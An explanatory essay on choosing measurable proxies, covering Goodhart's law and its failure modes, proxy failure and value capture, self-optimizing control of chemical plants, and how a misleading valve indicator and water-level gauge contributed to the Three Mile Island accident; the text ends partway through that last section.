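# Choosing Measurable Proxies That Stay Informative About a Goal

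## What a proxy is and when it tells you about a goal

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something they want but cannot measure, or cannot measure soon enough. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Engineers, economists, doctors and computer scientists have all found that a proxy can track a goal for years, then stop tracking it soon after people begin to act on the proxy.

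A traveller looking for dinner in an unfamiliar town can't taste the food before she sits down, so she uses the length of the queue outside each restaurant as a proxy for its quality. A long queue is usually some evidence of good food, because some of the people in it have eaten there before.

A goal is the outcome someone actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Her goal is a good dinner. An observable is a quantity that someone can measure in time to use it, such as the length of the queue or the prices on the menu. Her own verdict on the food comes too late to help her choose. Scientific journals have the same timing problem. As Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn, points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), journals would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept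 it, but that information isn't available when the editor must decide.

A proxy is an observable that someone uses in place of the goal. A target is the value of an observable that someone tries to reach or hold, such as the ten people a restaurant owner wants outside his door at eight every evening. The target is attainable if the restaurant can reach it under the conditions it will face without breaking its constraints. In a village of forty people, it probably can't.

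A proxy is informative when learning its value changes what one should expect of the goal, under the conditions and actions in question. A coach party can double a restaurant's queue while the cooking stays the same. This is a disturbance, a change from outside that the decision-maker does not control. The queue may also mean something different in August than in January, when only locals eat out. January and August are then different regimes. A regime is a range of conditions within which the proxy and the goal keep the same relation.

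### Reading, selecting and steering

People use proxies in three ways. They read a proxy to estimate the current state of the goal, select by it when they choose among existing options, and steer by it when they change the system to move the proxy.

The traveller reads the queue when she uses its length to guess how good one restaurant is, and selects by it when she walks to the restaurant with the longest queue. The owner steers by it when he changes the restaurant to make the queue longer. If he closes one of his two tills, the queue grows but the food stays the same. The queue was informative for the traveller, at least until he did this, but he can't use its growth to judge whether he has improved anything. If he had hired a better cook instead, the queue would also have grown, but because the food was better. The queue's usefulness for steering therefore depends on how he lengthens it.

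Conversely, a proxy can be useless for selecting but good for steering. If every kitchen in town keeps its oven at the same temperature, oven temperature won't help anyone find the best restaurant. But a cook who turned the oven down by a hundred degrees would soon notice the effect on dinner.

### Four ways the link breaks

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of breakdown that the law covers.

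A system can be in various states. Each state s has a goal value G(s), which the decision-maker cannot act on directly, and a proxy value M(s), which the decision-maker can. The decision-maker picks a threshold c and keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c. For the traveller, a state is a restaurant and c might be eight people in the queue. Raising c is one way to increase optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone selects or adjusts actions to improve the proxy.

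Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for measurement error, which is enough to cause regressional failure. The restaurant with the longest queue in town probably has both good food and some luck, such as a tour guide who happened to stop there. Dinner there will tend to be good, but not as good as you would expect from the queue.

In extremal failure, the pressure pushes the proxy outside the regime in which it tracked the goal. A wind gauge can track wind damage closely until the wind exceeds what the instrument can take, and above that point it may read low. Ranking storms by the gauge then becomes unreliable for the storms that matter most. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from a more ordinary mistake, in which one relation holds everywhere but somebody has fitted too simple a curve to a narrow range of data, such as a straight line that fits very well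 over that range but is badly wrong beyond it.

Causal failure requires an intervention. Someone changes the proxy, but the goal does not move because the proxy does not cause it. A teacher can raise marks by altering the register, but the pupils learn nothing. The failure can also be partial. Two tests may correlate because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills every pupil in that skill, scores on one test become a weaker guide to scores on the other. This failure can occur even when the person intervening understands the system. A developer who understands wind will still slow it by filling a windy valley with windmills, and the old measurements will no longer describe the valley.

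Adversarial failure occurs when someone judged by the proxy raises it without serving the goal. A restaurant owner who knows that travellers follow queues can pay six students to stand outside. A traveller who follows the queue may then choose the restaurant whose owner has the least confidence in his food. Manheim and Garrabrant connect adversarial failure with Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. The adversary works only by causing one of the other three failures or making it worse.

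### What noise does to a selection

Regressional failure is the only unavoidable one of the four, because every inexact measure has it. It is also the mildest, as some arithmetic shows.

Let M = G + error, where the goal and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A restaurant turns up with M = 4. Goal and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the 4, and the expected goal is 2. More generally, for a normal goal and error that both average zero,

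E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

With a noisier proxy, whose error has variance 3, the same reading of 4 gives an expected goal of only 1.

A proxy value of 4 gives an expected goal value of 2, which is lower than the 4 suggests at face value but still far above the town's average of 0. A proxy value of 3 gives an expected 1.5 and a proxy value of 1 gives 0.5, so the shrinkage doesn't change the order of the options. If the traveller can pick only one restaurant and knows nothing else, she should pick the one with the highest proxy value and expect its goal value to be half that.

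A threshold works much the same way. If she keeps only restaurants with M ≥ 2, about 8 percent remain. Their proxy values average 2.64 and their food averages 1.32. If she could taste everything and pick the best 8 percent, their food would average 1.87. Her loss, meaning how much worse the goal turns out than under the best possible action, is therefore 0.55. Although the queue was a good way to make the shortlist, it is a poor way to rank the restaurants on it, because the correlation between queue and food is only 0.37 within the shortlist, compared with 0.71 across the whole town.

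These figures depend on the bell curve. If extreme values are much more common in the error than in the goal, the expected value of the goal can stop rising as the proxy increases.

### Choosing a measure, and overweighting it

Decision analysts also use proxies when they help clients compare alternatives, such as power-plant sites. For each objective, they need an attribute, which is a scale that records how far each alternative achieves it. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) complained that people give too little thought to choosing attributes, and they distinguished three kinds. A natural attribute is one that people already interpret in the same way, such as dollars for the objective of keeping costs down. A constructed attribute is a scale built for the purpose, such as a five-step scale of local support for a new plant. A proxy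 attribute measures the objective indirectly, as tonnes of a pollutant do when the objective is to prevent illness.

Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to have five properties. It should be unambiguous, so that a given consequence corresponds to a clear level on the scale. It should be comprehensive, covering the full range of possible consequences. It should be direct, describing the consequence that people care about. It should be operational, meaning analysts can get the data and people can make trade-offs with it. And it should be understandable to those who use it. Tonnes of pollutant is an attribute with most of these properties, but it isn't direct, because getting from tonnage to illness requires a theory of how pollution affects lungs.

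In practice, people tend to favor "operational" proxies over "direct" ones. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a later paper on measurement and incentives, gives the example of the h-index, a citation-based score for a scientist's research contributions. The physicist J. E. Hirsch, who proposed it, recommended it as "easily computable" from an existing database. According to the paper, the available data largely dictated the choice.

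A proxy can also distort a decision when the person making it is honest and knows that it is a proxy. Keeney and Howard Raiffa argued in 1976 that to state a preference over a proxy, a person must both guess how the proxy bears on the objective and decide how much the objective matters. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) tested how well people do this in a pollution-control problem, in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*. When people judged the proxy directly, they gave it too much weight compared with the weight implied by their own judgments about the ultimate objective, though they had no reason to game anything. One experiment on one problem is weak evidence about how large the effect is elsewhere.

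One possible remedy is to have people do the two jobs separately. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a procedure for a decision-maker given a ready-made list of attributes. She first works out her objectives, then predicts how well each option would do on them, and only then states her preferences over the objectives.

In a more complete version of the mistake, which accounting researchers call surrogation, managers lose sight of the goal behind a measure and treat the measure as the goal. This can happen even to managers whose pay doesn't depend on the measure.

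### Whether people should use proxies at all

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why anyone with a complicated goal ends up using a proxy. First, the goal is usually impossible to observe directly. Second, nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, so even a careful measure will miss some. Third, a decision-maker has to choose, and choosing consistently means ranking the options on a single scale, whether or not anybody writes it down.

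In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague offered a bounty for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. The city could not continuously count its living rats, and even with a count it would not have known whom to pay. Tails were easy to count. Residents brought in thousands of them, and soon people saw rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the city ended the scheme, the farmers released their stock and the rat population surged.

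John and colleagues call this proxy failure, meaning any divergence, even partial, of the proxy from the goal. They argue that pressure towards it arises when the proxy both has consequences for those it measures and can be raised in enough ways that bypass the goal. These ways often take less effort, as when cutting off a rat's tail is easier than getting rid of the rat. They expect the danger to grow with the complexity of the system, though they concede that nobody has rigorously tested this.

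Proxies under pressure to fail don't always fail. Some are so tightly causally tied to the goal that nobody can fake them. Others inflate but stay informative because everyone's score rises together and the ranking stays the same. A decision-maker who is harmed by his own bad measurements also has a reason to fix them. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza, who co-wrote the proxy-failure paper with three others, recommended combining several proxies that measure different aspects of the goal as a remedy. He acknowledged that people then keep finding gaps and adding measures to close them, until a hospital's doctors spend their time on paperwork.

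The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries instead that a measure can change what people want. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who wore step counters on a long European holiday and turned down the opera because it involved too little walking. They didn't cheat, and they presumably got their steps, but what they wanted had changed. Nguyen calls it value capture when a person or group adopts a value from outside without adapting it to their own circumstances. His larger example, drawn from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is American law schools. Before *U.S. News and World Report* began to rank the schools, some concentrated on research, others on corporate work or on serving poor communities, and applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit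 them.

Nguyen accepts that people need simple rules in daily life, and he doesn't criticize those who keep a proxy under review, such as a walker who counts steps for a few months, asks whether her body feels better, and drops the counter if it doesn't. He also grants that people often choose value capture freely because it motivates them. He objects that an institution's metric has to be something it can count at scale and compare across departments, so a person who adopts the metric unchanged lets those needs shape what she cares about.

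In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy by definition omits part of what people value, yet people can still do better with one than without. He therefore uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020 to ask when maximising a proxy makes the outcome worse. In the model, the goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and every feature draws on the same limited resources. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still going to an omitted feature could be moved to an included one to raise the proxy further.

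Whether maximising a proxy that omits part of the goal does harm depends on the starting point. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, the goal is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best attainable state has x and y both near 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If someone maximises happiness alone, beauty ends at zero and happiness at about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), where the total is 6, the total can rise to nearly 6.6 while there is still budget to spare, but it then falls to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), where the total is 4, the same policy leaves people slightly better off.

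Neth turns the contrast into a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state that drives this feature to its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually does worse than doing nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible for most things people care about, and it is convincing for a university department that maximises its number of publications and lets their significance fall to zero. He also shows when a proxy is still the better choice. In his happiness example, the loss from maximising the proxy is about 2.4, so people should stay with it if the burden of measuring and pursuing the full goal would outweigh that loss.

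The argument concerns the limit of optimisation, and it gives no estimate of how soon the damage comes. It also leaves out strategic behaviour, which was the main cause of the failure in Hanoi. Still, the remedy Neth finds most plausible, which Nguyen's walker could also use, is to push the proxy for a while, stop when the goal starts to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires noticing that the goal is getting worse, though not measuring by how much. Even noticing can be difficult, because the effects may take time to appear and a decline may have an unrelated cause. The walker can pay attention to how her body feels, whereas the officials in Hanoi saw a growing number of tails and learned that something was wrong when people noticed rats without them.

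## Choosing which measurement to hold constant in a chemical plant

In *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (2004), Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, used a marathon runner to explain how to operate a chemical plant. The runner wants the shortest possible time, but she doesn't learn it until she finishes. During the race she can only adjust how hard she works. Skogestad considered four quantities she could hold steady while she runs.

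A runner choosing what to hold constant could stay one metre behind the leader, but this fails if the leader is too fast for her or if she runs alone. She could hold her speed constant, but on a hilly course she ought to slow down on the climbs, and may have to if they are steep. Heart rate is a better choice because keeping it constant makes her slow down uphill and speed up downhill, without having to measure the slope. The lactate concentration in her muscles would also work, but it is harder to measure during a race.

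The operators of a chemical plant want to minimise its cost, J(u, d), where u is the settings they can change, such as valve positions, and d is the disturbances, such as a change in the composition of the raw material. Each d has its own best settings, u_opt(d), and lowest cost, J_opt(d). If the operators could measure every disturbance and had a perfect model of the plant, a computer could work out the best settings continuously. Some plants run a version of this, known as real-time optimisation, but the software usually has to wait for the plant to settle before it can estimate the disturbances. If disturbances arrive faster than the plant settles, the computed settings are always out of date.

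Self-optimizing control is a simpler arrangement. Engineers choose an observable c, which can be one measurement or a combination of several, and an automatic controller adjusts u to keep c at a constant value, its setpoint. The loss is

L = J(u, d) − J_opt(d),

and the arrangement counts as self-optimizing if L stays acceptable without anyone changing the setpoint. The controller can be quite ordinary. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, in *Self-Optimizing Control*, a 2017 survey of the field, stress that the term describes the choice of c. Engineers make that choice in advance, with the help of a model.

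The plant holds c at a set value instead of making it as large as possible. Similarly, a baker holds the oven at 200 °C because the cookbook gives that temperature, and a hotter oven would not make a better cake. Skogestad treats a company's key performance indicators the same way. Each has a best value somewhere in the middle, because a firm that minimized its energy use per unit or its administrative staff would spend too much doing so. In Neth's argument, by contrast, people push the proxies without limit.

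### From Foss to Skogestad

In 1973 the chemical engineer A. S. Foss published a critique of process control theory. He asked which variables engineers should measure, which inputs they should manipulate, and how they should link the two. Engineers could find plenty in control theory on how to hold a variable at its setpoint, but very little on which variable to hold.

In 1980, Morari, Stephanopoulos and Arkun proposed looking for a function of the plant's variables that, "when held constant, leads automatically to the optimal adjustments" of the inputs. They suggested comparing candidates by their loss. Few people took this up. In *Plantwide control* (2000), Skogestad suspected that this was partly because their only example had its best operating point at the plant's limits, where the choice of variable is easy.

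Skogestad changed their idea by asking for acceptable adjustments instead of optimal ones and by accounting for sensor and controller errors. Including these errors can reverse the ranking of the candidate measurements.

### Four rules for a good variable

Holding c at a constant setpoint causes a loss for two reasons. A disturbance can move the best value of c away from the setpoint, which Skogestad calls setpoint error. An inaccurate sensor or a poorly working controller can also keep c away from its setpoint, which he calls implementation error.

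Suppose there is only one input u. Near the optimum, the loss is approximately

L ≈ ½ J_uu (u − u_opt)²,

where J_uu is the curvature of the cost, meaning how sharply it rises on either side of the best setting. Let G be the gain, the amount by which c changes when u changes by one unit. An error of e in c then produces an error of e/G in u, so

L ≈ ½ J_uu (e/G)²,

where e is the sum of the setpoint error and the implementation error.

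Skogestad's rules follow from this formula. The best value of c should barely change when disturbances occur, which keeps the setpoint error small. Engineers should be able to measure and control c accurately, which keeps the implementation error small. c should also respond strongly to u, because with a large gain, a given error in c causes only a small error in u. If there are several inputs, the variables held constant shouldn't be closely correlated. For example, two thermometers side by side give almost the same reading, so holding both constant adds little to holding one constant.

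A variable needs to meet all of these conditions. For example, the three fractions in a mixture of three substances always add up to 1, so the best value of their sum stays the same under any disturbance. But the sum is useless as a variable to hold constant, because adjusting the valves cannot change it.

Under the first rule, the best value of c should stay the same when a disturbance occurs. But c itself must change, because the controller has to detect the disturbance through it. Morari and his co-authors wrote that c should ideally be independent of the disturbances, and Skogestad corrects them on this point. The runner's heart rate climbs as soon as she reaches the hill, so she knows to slow down, but the heart rate she should aim for is about the same as on the flat.

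### The perfect variable that does worst

Skogestad's smallest example has the cost function J = (u − d)². The best setting is u = d, where the cost is zero, but nobody measures the disturbance d. Both d and the measurement error can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The engineers can hold one of three variables at zero. Since J_uu is 2 here, the loss is (e/G)².

| Variable held at zero | Gain G | Largest setpoint error | Largest measurement error | Worst loss |
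|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | (1 / 0.1)² = 100 |
| 20u | 20 | 20 | 1 | (21 / 20)² ≈ 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 10 | 5 | 1 | (6 / 10)² = 0.36 |

The first variable is zero exactly when the plant is at its optimum, whatever the disturbance, so with a perfect sensor its loss would be zero. But the signal is so weak that the controller has to move u by 10 to cancel a measurement error of 1. Simply keeping u fixed at zero would limit the loss to at most 1.

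Holding 20u constant is almost the same as never adjusting u. The measurement error hardly matters, but u doesn't respond to the disturbance at all. Holding the third variable, 10u − 5d, at zero is a compromise. It makes u change by half as much as the disturbance, and the gain is large enough that measurement error does little harm. This is the best of the three choices, although it wouldn't be if either measurement error or disturbances were absent.

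### Three ways to find the variable

Engineers can find a good variable by brute force, which Skogestad calls direct loss evaluation. They list the disturbances they expect and use a model of the plant to compute the lowest possible cost under each. Then they fix a candidate variable at its setpoint in the model and compute the cost under the same disturbances, and also with an error in the variable itself. The loss is the difference between this cost and the lowest possible one, and they rank the candidates by their average or worst loss. The method relies heavily on the model, which has to predict both the best operation and the operation that each candidate would produce.

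The calculation can contradict an engineer's intuition. Skogestad tried eight variables on a simple reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, and B then turns into the waste C. He measured the loss in percentage points of B in the mixture and considered an average loss of up to 0.5 acceptable. With A and C in the feed, holding the residence time (the average time the material spends in the reactor) constant worked best, with an average loss of 0.10. Holding the concentration of A constant gave an average loss of 0.52. When he replaced the C in the feed with B, the ranking almost reversed. The concentration of A did best, with a loss of 0.18, and residence time gave a loss of 0.81. He found no easy physical explanation for either result.

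Testing every possible set of variables in a large plant takes a lot of computation. Choosing five variables from 60 measurements gives about 5.5 million sets, and the model has to simulate each one under every disturbance. Engineers therefore often screen the candidates first with local methods, which approximate the plant near its normal operating point. A good variable has to work at least near that point.

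One of these, the null-space method, finds a combination of measurements whose best value stays the same when disturbances change. In the example, the second and third variables are 20u and 10u − 5d. When d rises by 1, the best setting of u also rises by 1, so the best value of the second variable rises by 20 and that of the third by 5. If the engineers subtract four times the third variable from the second, these changes cancel, and they can hold the result at zero for any value of d. In general, they collect the changes in the measurements' best values in a matrix F and look for weights H such that HF = 0. They need at least as many independent measurements as there are inputs and disturbances together. They calculate F from the model, so they rely on it to predict how the best operation shifts when a disturbance arrives.

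The combination is −20(u − d). This is the variable that had a loss of 100, with its sign reversed and 200 times the gain. If both measurements can be wrong by 1, the worst loss is (5/20)², or about 0.06. Jäschke and colleagues report 0.0425 because they limit the combined size of the errors. Either way, combining two mediocre measurements gives a better variable than any of the three measurements alone. However, the method can also produce a useless variable. If the engineers could also measure u directly, they might subtract 20 times that measurement from 20u. The best value of the result never moves, but only because the result is always zero.

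The null-space method chooses weights without accounting for measurement error, but engineers have since found formulas that include it. In *Work on self-optimizing control*, an overview of the research, Skogestad says he at first thought that including the error would require a numerical search.

Ignoring noise, the ideal variable to hold constant is the gradient, the slope of the cost with respect to u. Its setpoint is always zero, because the gradient is zero at the optimum under every disturbance. In the example, the gradient is 2(u − d), so the weak first variable and the null-space combination are both multiples of it. Near the optimum, the loss is proportional to the square of the gradient, so one way to judge any other variable is by how well it approximates the gradient. However, the formula for the gradient generally contains unmeasured quantities. Engineers have to use the model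 to reconstruct the gradient from the available measurements, or change a setting on the plant and observe how the cost responds.

### A propylene column

Skogestad also tried direct evaluation on a model of an industrial distillation column with 110 theoretical stages. The column separates propylene, the valuable product that leaves at the top, from propane, which leaves at the bottom and goes back for reprocessing. At a feed of one kilomole a minute, it earns a bit over $4 a minute. He wanted a variable that, when held constant, would keep the loss under each disturbance below $0.04 a minute, or about $20,000 a year.

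The top product must be at least 99.5 percent propylene. One controller maintains that purity, which leaves one more variable to choose. The candidates in the table include the reflux, the condensed liquid that operators return to the top of the column, and the vapour that rises through the column. The losses are in dollars a minute.

| Held constant | Feed rate up 30% | Propylene in feed falls from 65% to 50% | Propylene in feed rises from 65% to 75% | 20% error in the variable |
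|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propylene in bottom product | 0 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Top product / feed | 0 | impossible | 2.530 | impossible |
| Reflux | 0.514 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.119 |
| Reflux / feed | 0 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.119 |
| Vapour / feed | 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.127 |
| Reflux / top product | 0 | 1.096 | 0.129 | 0.130 |

Holding the bottom composition constant is the best choice in theory, but composition analysers are expensive and often unreliable, and controlling the purity at both ends of a column is difficult because each control loop disturbs the other. Skogestad therefore chose to hold the ratio of reflux to feed constant, which needs only flow meters. This works even better than holding the composition constant when the feed changes.

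The ratio is more sensitive to its own errors, though. With a 20 percent error, the column loses $0.119 a minute, three times what he was willing to accept. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so the ratio would have to stay within about 12 percent of its setpoint. Choosing the ratio depends on flow meters being that accurate, which seems reasonable to expect. The figures also come from a steady-state model, so they leave out any losses while the column is settling.

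### Targets the plant can reach

The 99.5 percent purity is an active constraint, a limit at which the plant should operate because it is most profitable there. Propylene sells for at least twice as much as the bottom product, so the company wants to leave as much propane in the propylene as the specification allows. A hundred-metre sprinter also performs best at a limit, maximum effort, so unlike the marathon runner she doesn't need to find a variable to hold constant. In many plants, active constraints determine most of the settings, and engineers only have to search for variables to determine the rest.

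Holding a constraint exactly at its limit costs nothing. But if the purity fluctuates around 99.5 percent, some of the product will fail the specification, so the operators aim a little higher. The distance from the limit is called the back-off. In the column, producing 99.6 percent purity instead of 99.5 costs about $0.09 a minute, or $47,000 a year. That is more than twice the loss Skogestad would accept, and it is about the same whichever second variable he holds constant. A controller that let the operators run closer to the limit would save more money than switching between the better candidates in the table.

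The active constraints can also change, and the right thing to hold constant changes with them. Suppose the column can carry at most 20 kilomoles of vapour a minute. Up to a feed of about 1.27 kilomoles a minute, the operators should accept all the feed and hold the ratio of vapour to feed at 15.70. Between 1.27 and 1.57, they should still accept all the feed, but run the vapour at its maximum and let more propylene escape at the bottom. Above 1.57, extra feed loses money, so they should reject some and hold the ratio at 12.77.

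In 2000 Skogestad recommended model predictive control, which uses a dynamic model to calculate control actions, for following constraints as they change. He now prefers a simpler approach. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) argues that ordinary controllers can often follow these changes if they are connected by selectors, which are logic elements that pass on the largest or smallest of several signals. He admits that until about ten years ago he shared the academic view that such schemes were ad hoc and not worth much study.

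One of Skogestad's examples is a separator that splits the flow from a well into gas and liquid. The operator wants as much production as possible, but opening the feed valve too far can drop the well pressure below 170 bar and damage the reservoir. If the gas compressor reaches full speed first, the separator pressure rises above its normal 70 bar, and a second controller, set at 71 bar, begins to close the feed valve. The selector always applies the smallest valve opening calculated by the controllers. Production therefore stays as high as the current bottleneck allows, with little back-off. The one-bar gap is meant to keep the two pressure controllers from counteracting each other, and Skogestad thinks it may be too small.

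Sometimes no setting satisfies every constraint. In a barn with one fan, the cows need carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and a temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a very cold day, running the fan fast enough to keep carbon dioxide below its limit will chill the barn below 5 °C. Someone has to decide in advance which target to give up, and Skogestad gives up the temperature target by putting the carbon dioxide selector last, closest to the fan.

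He then adds a heater and a longer list of priorities. The heater starts at 4 °C. If it reaches full power and the temperature still falls to 0 °C, the fan slows down, and the carbon dioxide may exceed 1,000. If the carbon dioxide reaches 3,000, which would make the cows sick, the fan speeds up again, even if the barn freezes. The system still can't always meet every target, but it gives them up in an order somebody chose.

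A setpoint can become unattainable even when no constraint was initially active. In the column, holding the top product at 64 percent of the feed works while the feed is 65 percent propylene. If the propylene falls to 50 percent, the feed no longer contains enough to supply that flow at the required purity.

The goal in the reactor is to produce as much B as possible. Engineers can measure the concentration of B directly, but it is the worst of the eight variables to hold constant. Under normal conditions, the highest achievable concentration is 20 percent. If the A in the feed drops from 80 to 60 percent, that maximum falls to 15 percent, and changing the amount of material in the reactor can't bring B back to 20. A controller set to hold B at 20 percent would then drive the reactor to one of its limits. Even without a disturbance, B is at its peak at the optimum, so the gain is zero and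 a small change in the input barely affects B.

Skogestad warns that the loss can stay small right up to the point where the plant runs out of feasible settings, so engineers can't use it to see the problem coming. Local methods don't detect the problem either, because they only examine conditions near the normal operating point. Engineers can choose a setpoint that is slightly worse under normal conditions but still attainable under bad ones, and for some plants this is the best policy.

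### What the method takes for granted

All these calculations depend on the model. Suppose the disturbance in the small example really changes the third measurement by 4 units instead of 5. The engineers would still hold the combination calculated from their model, and u would follow only 80 percent of the disturbance. The loss would reach 0.04 even with perfect sensors, which is still far below 0.36. Larger model errors can do more harm, as the reversed ranking in the reactor suggests. Skogestad counts model errors as disturbances, so engineers can test a variable against them, but only against the ones they think of.

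The local methods also assume that the same constraints stay active. If the active constraints change, the engineers may need a separate set of variables for each combination. Ten constraints that can each be active or inactive have 1,024 combinations, although a real plant would probably operate in only some of them. Jäschke and colleagues describe attempts to find one set of variables that satisfies every constraint throughout, while accepting some loss, but such a set may not exist.

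The method also assumes that J is the right cost. If energy became five times as expensive, the optimal share of propylene in the bottom product would rise from 4 to about 14 percent. But a price change doesn't affect the column's temperatures, flows or compositions, so the controllers will keep holding the old setpoints until somebody notices the new price and recomputes them. It is even harder to notice something that J left out from the start. Skogestad mentions the common complaint that companies maximise their present share price when they should care about long-term profit, but sets it aside. Self-optimizing control would work equally well for either objective.

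### Variables for the whole operating range

Researchers have recently tried to replace the local approximation with variables that perform well under all the conditions in which the plant might operate. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) first describes when the measurements contain enough information to find the optimum. If there are at least as many independent measurements as inputs and disturbances together, and no two situations produce the same measurements, an engineer can in principle work out the disturbance from the measurements, and then the best input from the disturbance. A perfect variable is then the difference between the current input and that best input, which the controller holds at zero.

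They also explain why nobody should try to hold the loss J − J_opt at zero, even if the measurements reveal it. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the input doesn't move it, and no feedback rule can keep it at zero, though that would be ideal in theory. This is the same reason that holding the concentration of B constant fails.

Zhou and colleagues assume no measurement noise. They note that if each sensor's error counts as another disturbance, there will always be more disturbances than measurements, so the perfect variable is unattainable. The example with the loss of 100 shows how much this assumption can matter.

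Engineers can rarely write down the perfect variable to hold constant, so Zhou and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. They use a model to compute the best operation under many disturbances, and the network learns to predict the best input from the measurements. A network can match the data well and still produce a variable that a controller can't hold, so they give more weight to errors that cost more money, and they penalise variables that respond poorly to the input or that could reach zero at more than one setting.

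The method was tested on two simulated plants. In the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem, plain fitting gave an average loss of 0.0437 in the units of the cost function, and the full method gave 0.0042. The largest loss fell from 0.30 to 0.03. Training took under three minutes, whereas an attempt to minimise the loss directly ran for four days without a satisfactory answer. The second plant extracts gold from ore in four tanks, with uncertain chemistry and a varying gold price. Here the price was one of the measurements, so the controlled variable could respond to it. The average loss fell from 0.088 to 0.025 and the largest from 1.25 to 0.13.

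Neither test shows how the variables would perform in a real plant, where the model is wrong in ways nobody planned. In a simulation of the gold plant with noisy sensors, Zhou and colleagues smoothed the variables with a filter whose time constant was almost 17 hours. This filter works when conditions change every 100 hours, as in the simulation, but it would be too slow for many disturbances.

The global method also covers only plants that have settled. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of variable by trial and error on a simulated reactor whose feed temperature fluctuates constantly. The reward penalised valve opening and any deviation of the concentration from its reference value, so the best possible score was zero. Their variable averaged −0.84, compared with −0.90 for the global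 method and −3.23 for what they call real-time optimisation. The comparison with real-time optimisation makes the other two methods look better than they should, because the optimiser's setpoint was based on a single feed temperature and never updated. Their variable's average reward was only slightly better than the global method's, but its reward also varied about half as much.

The more useful result may be that the variable can keep learning after installation. Zhuo and colleagues changed the reactor's volume from 7.08 to 6.90 cubic metres to imitate a faulty model, and the pretrained variable adapted better than one trained from scratch. This was an easy test, since the volumes differ by less than 3 percent. The learning also needs the reward at each step, which depends on the concentration. Zhuo and colleagues had left the concentration out of the controller's measurements because it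 is difficult to measure in real time.

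## How the water-level gauge misled operators at Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had to keep water over the reactor core, because bare fuel overheats even after the reactor has shut down. They had no instrument that measured how much water was in the reactor, so they used the water level in a tank as a proxy and tried to hold it steady. On 28 March 1979, they spent more than two hours trying to keep that level down while the reactor's cooling water drained away.

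The gauge was working, and nobody stood to gain from a misleading reading. A second proxy, a light on the control panel, hid the leak.

### A light that showed the command

The accident began at 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the water that cools the reactor, so the cooling water heated up, expanded and raised the pressure. At 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 above normal, a relief valve opened to let steam out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open.

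The light for this valve showed only whether the power that opened it was on. When the power went off, the operators assumed the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line.

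A command signal shows what a device was told to do, while a state signal shows what it is doing. The two always agree when the valve works, so the light would have seemed reliable for years. They disagree only when the valve is faulty, which is when an operator most needs to know its position.

The operators had one indirect signal of the valve's state. Steam escaping through the valve heats the drain pipe below it, and one emergency procedure treated a pipe temperature of 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the pipe was often at about 198 °F. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F that morning, but the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230 °F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's first opening.

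An indicator that correctly shows a valve's position is also useless if nobody sees it. Two lights on the panel showed that two other valves, which should have let emergency water into the steam generators, were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the operators missed the other for eight minutes. That mistake had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted them from the leak.

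### Why the level rose as the water drained

At Three Mile Island, the tank, called the pressurizer, normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Operators can heat the water to make more steam, which raises the pressure throughout the cooling system and keeps the water in the reactor from boiling.

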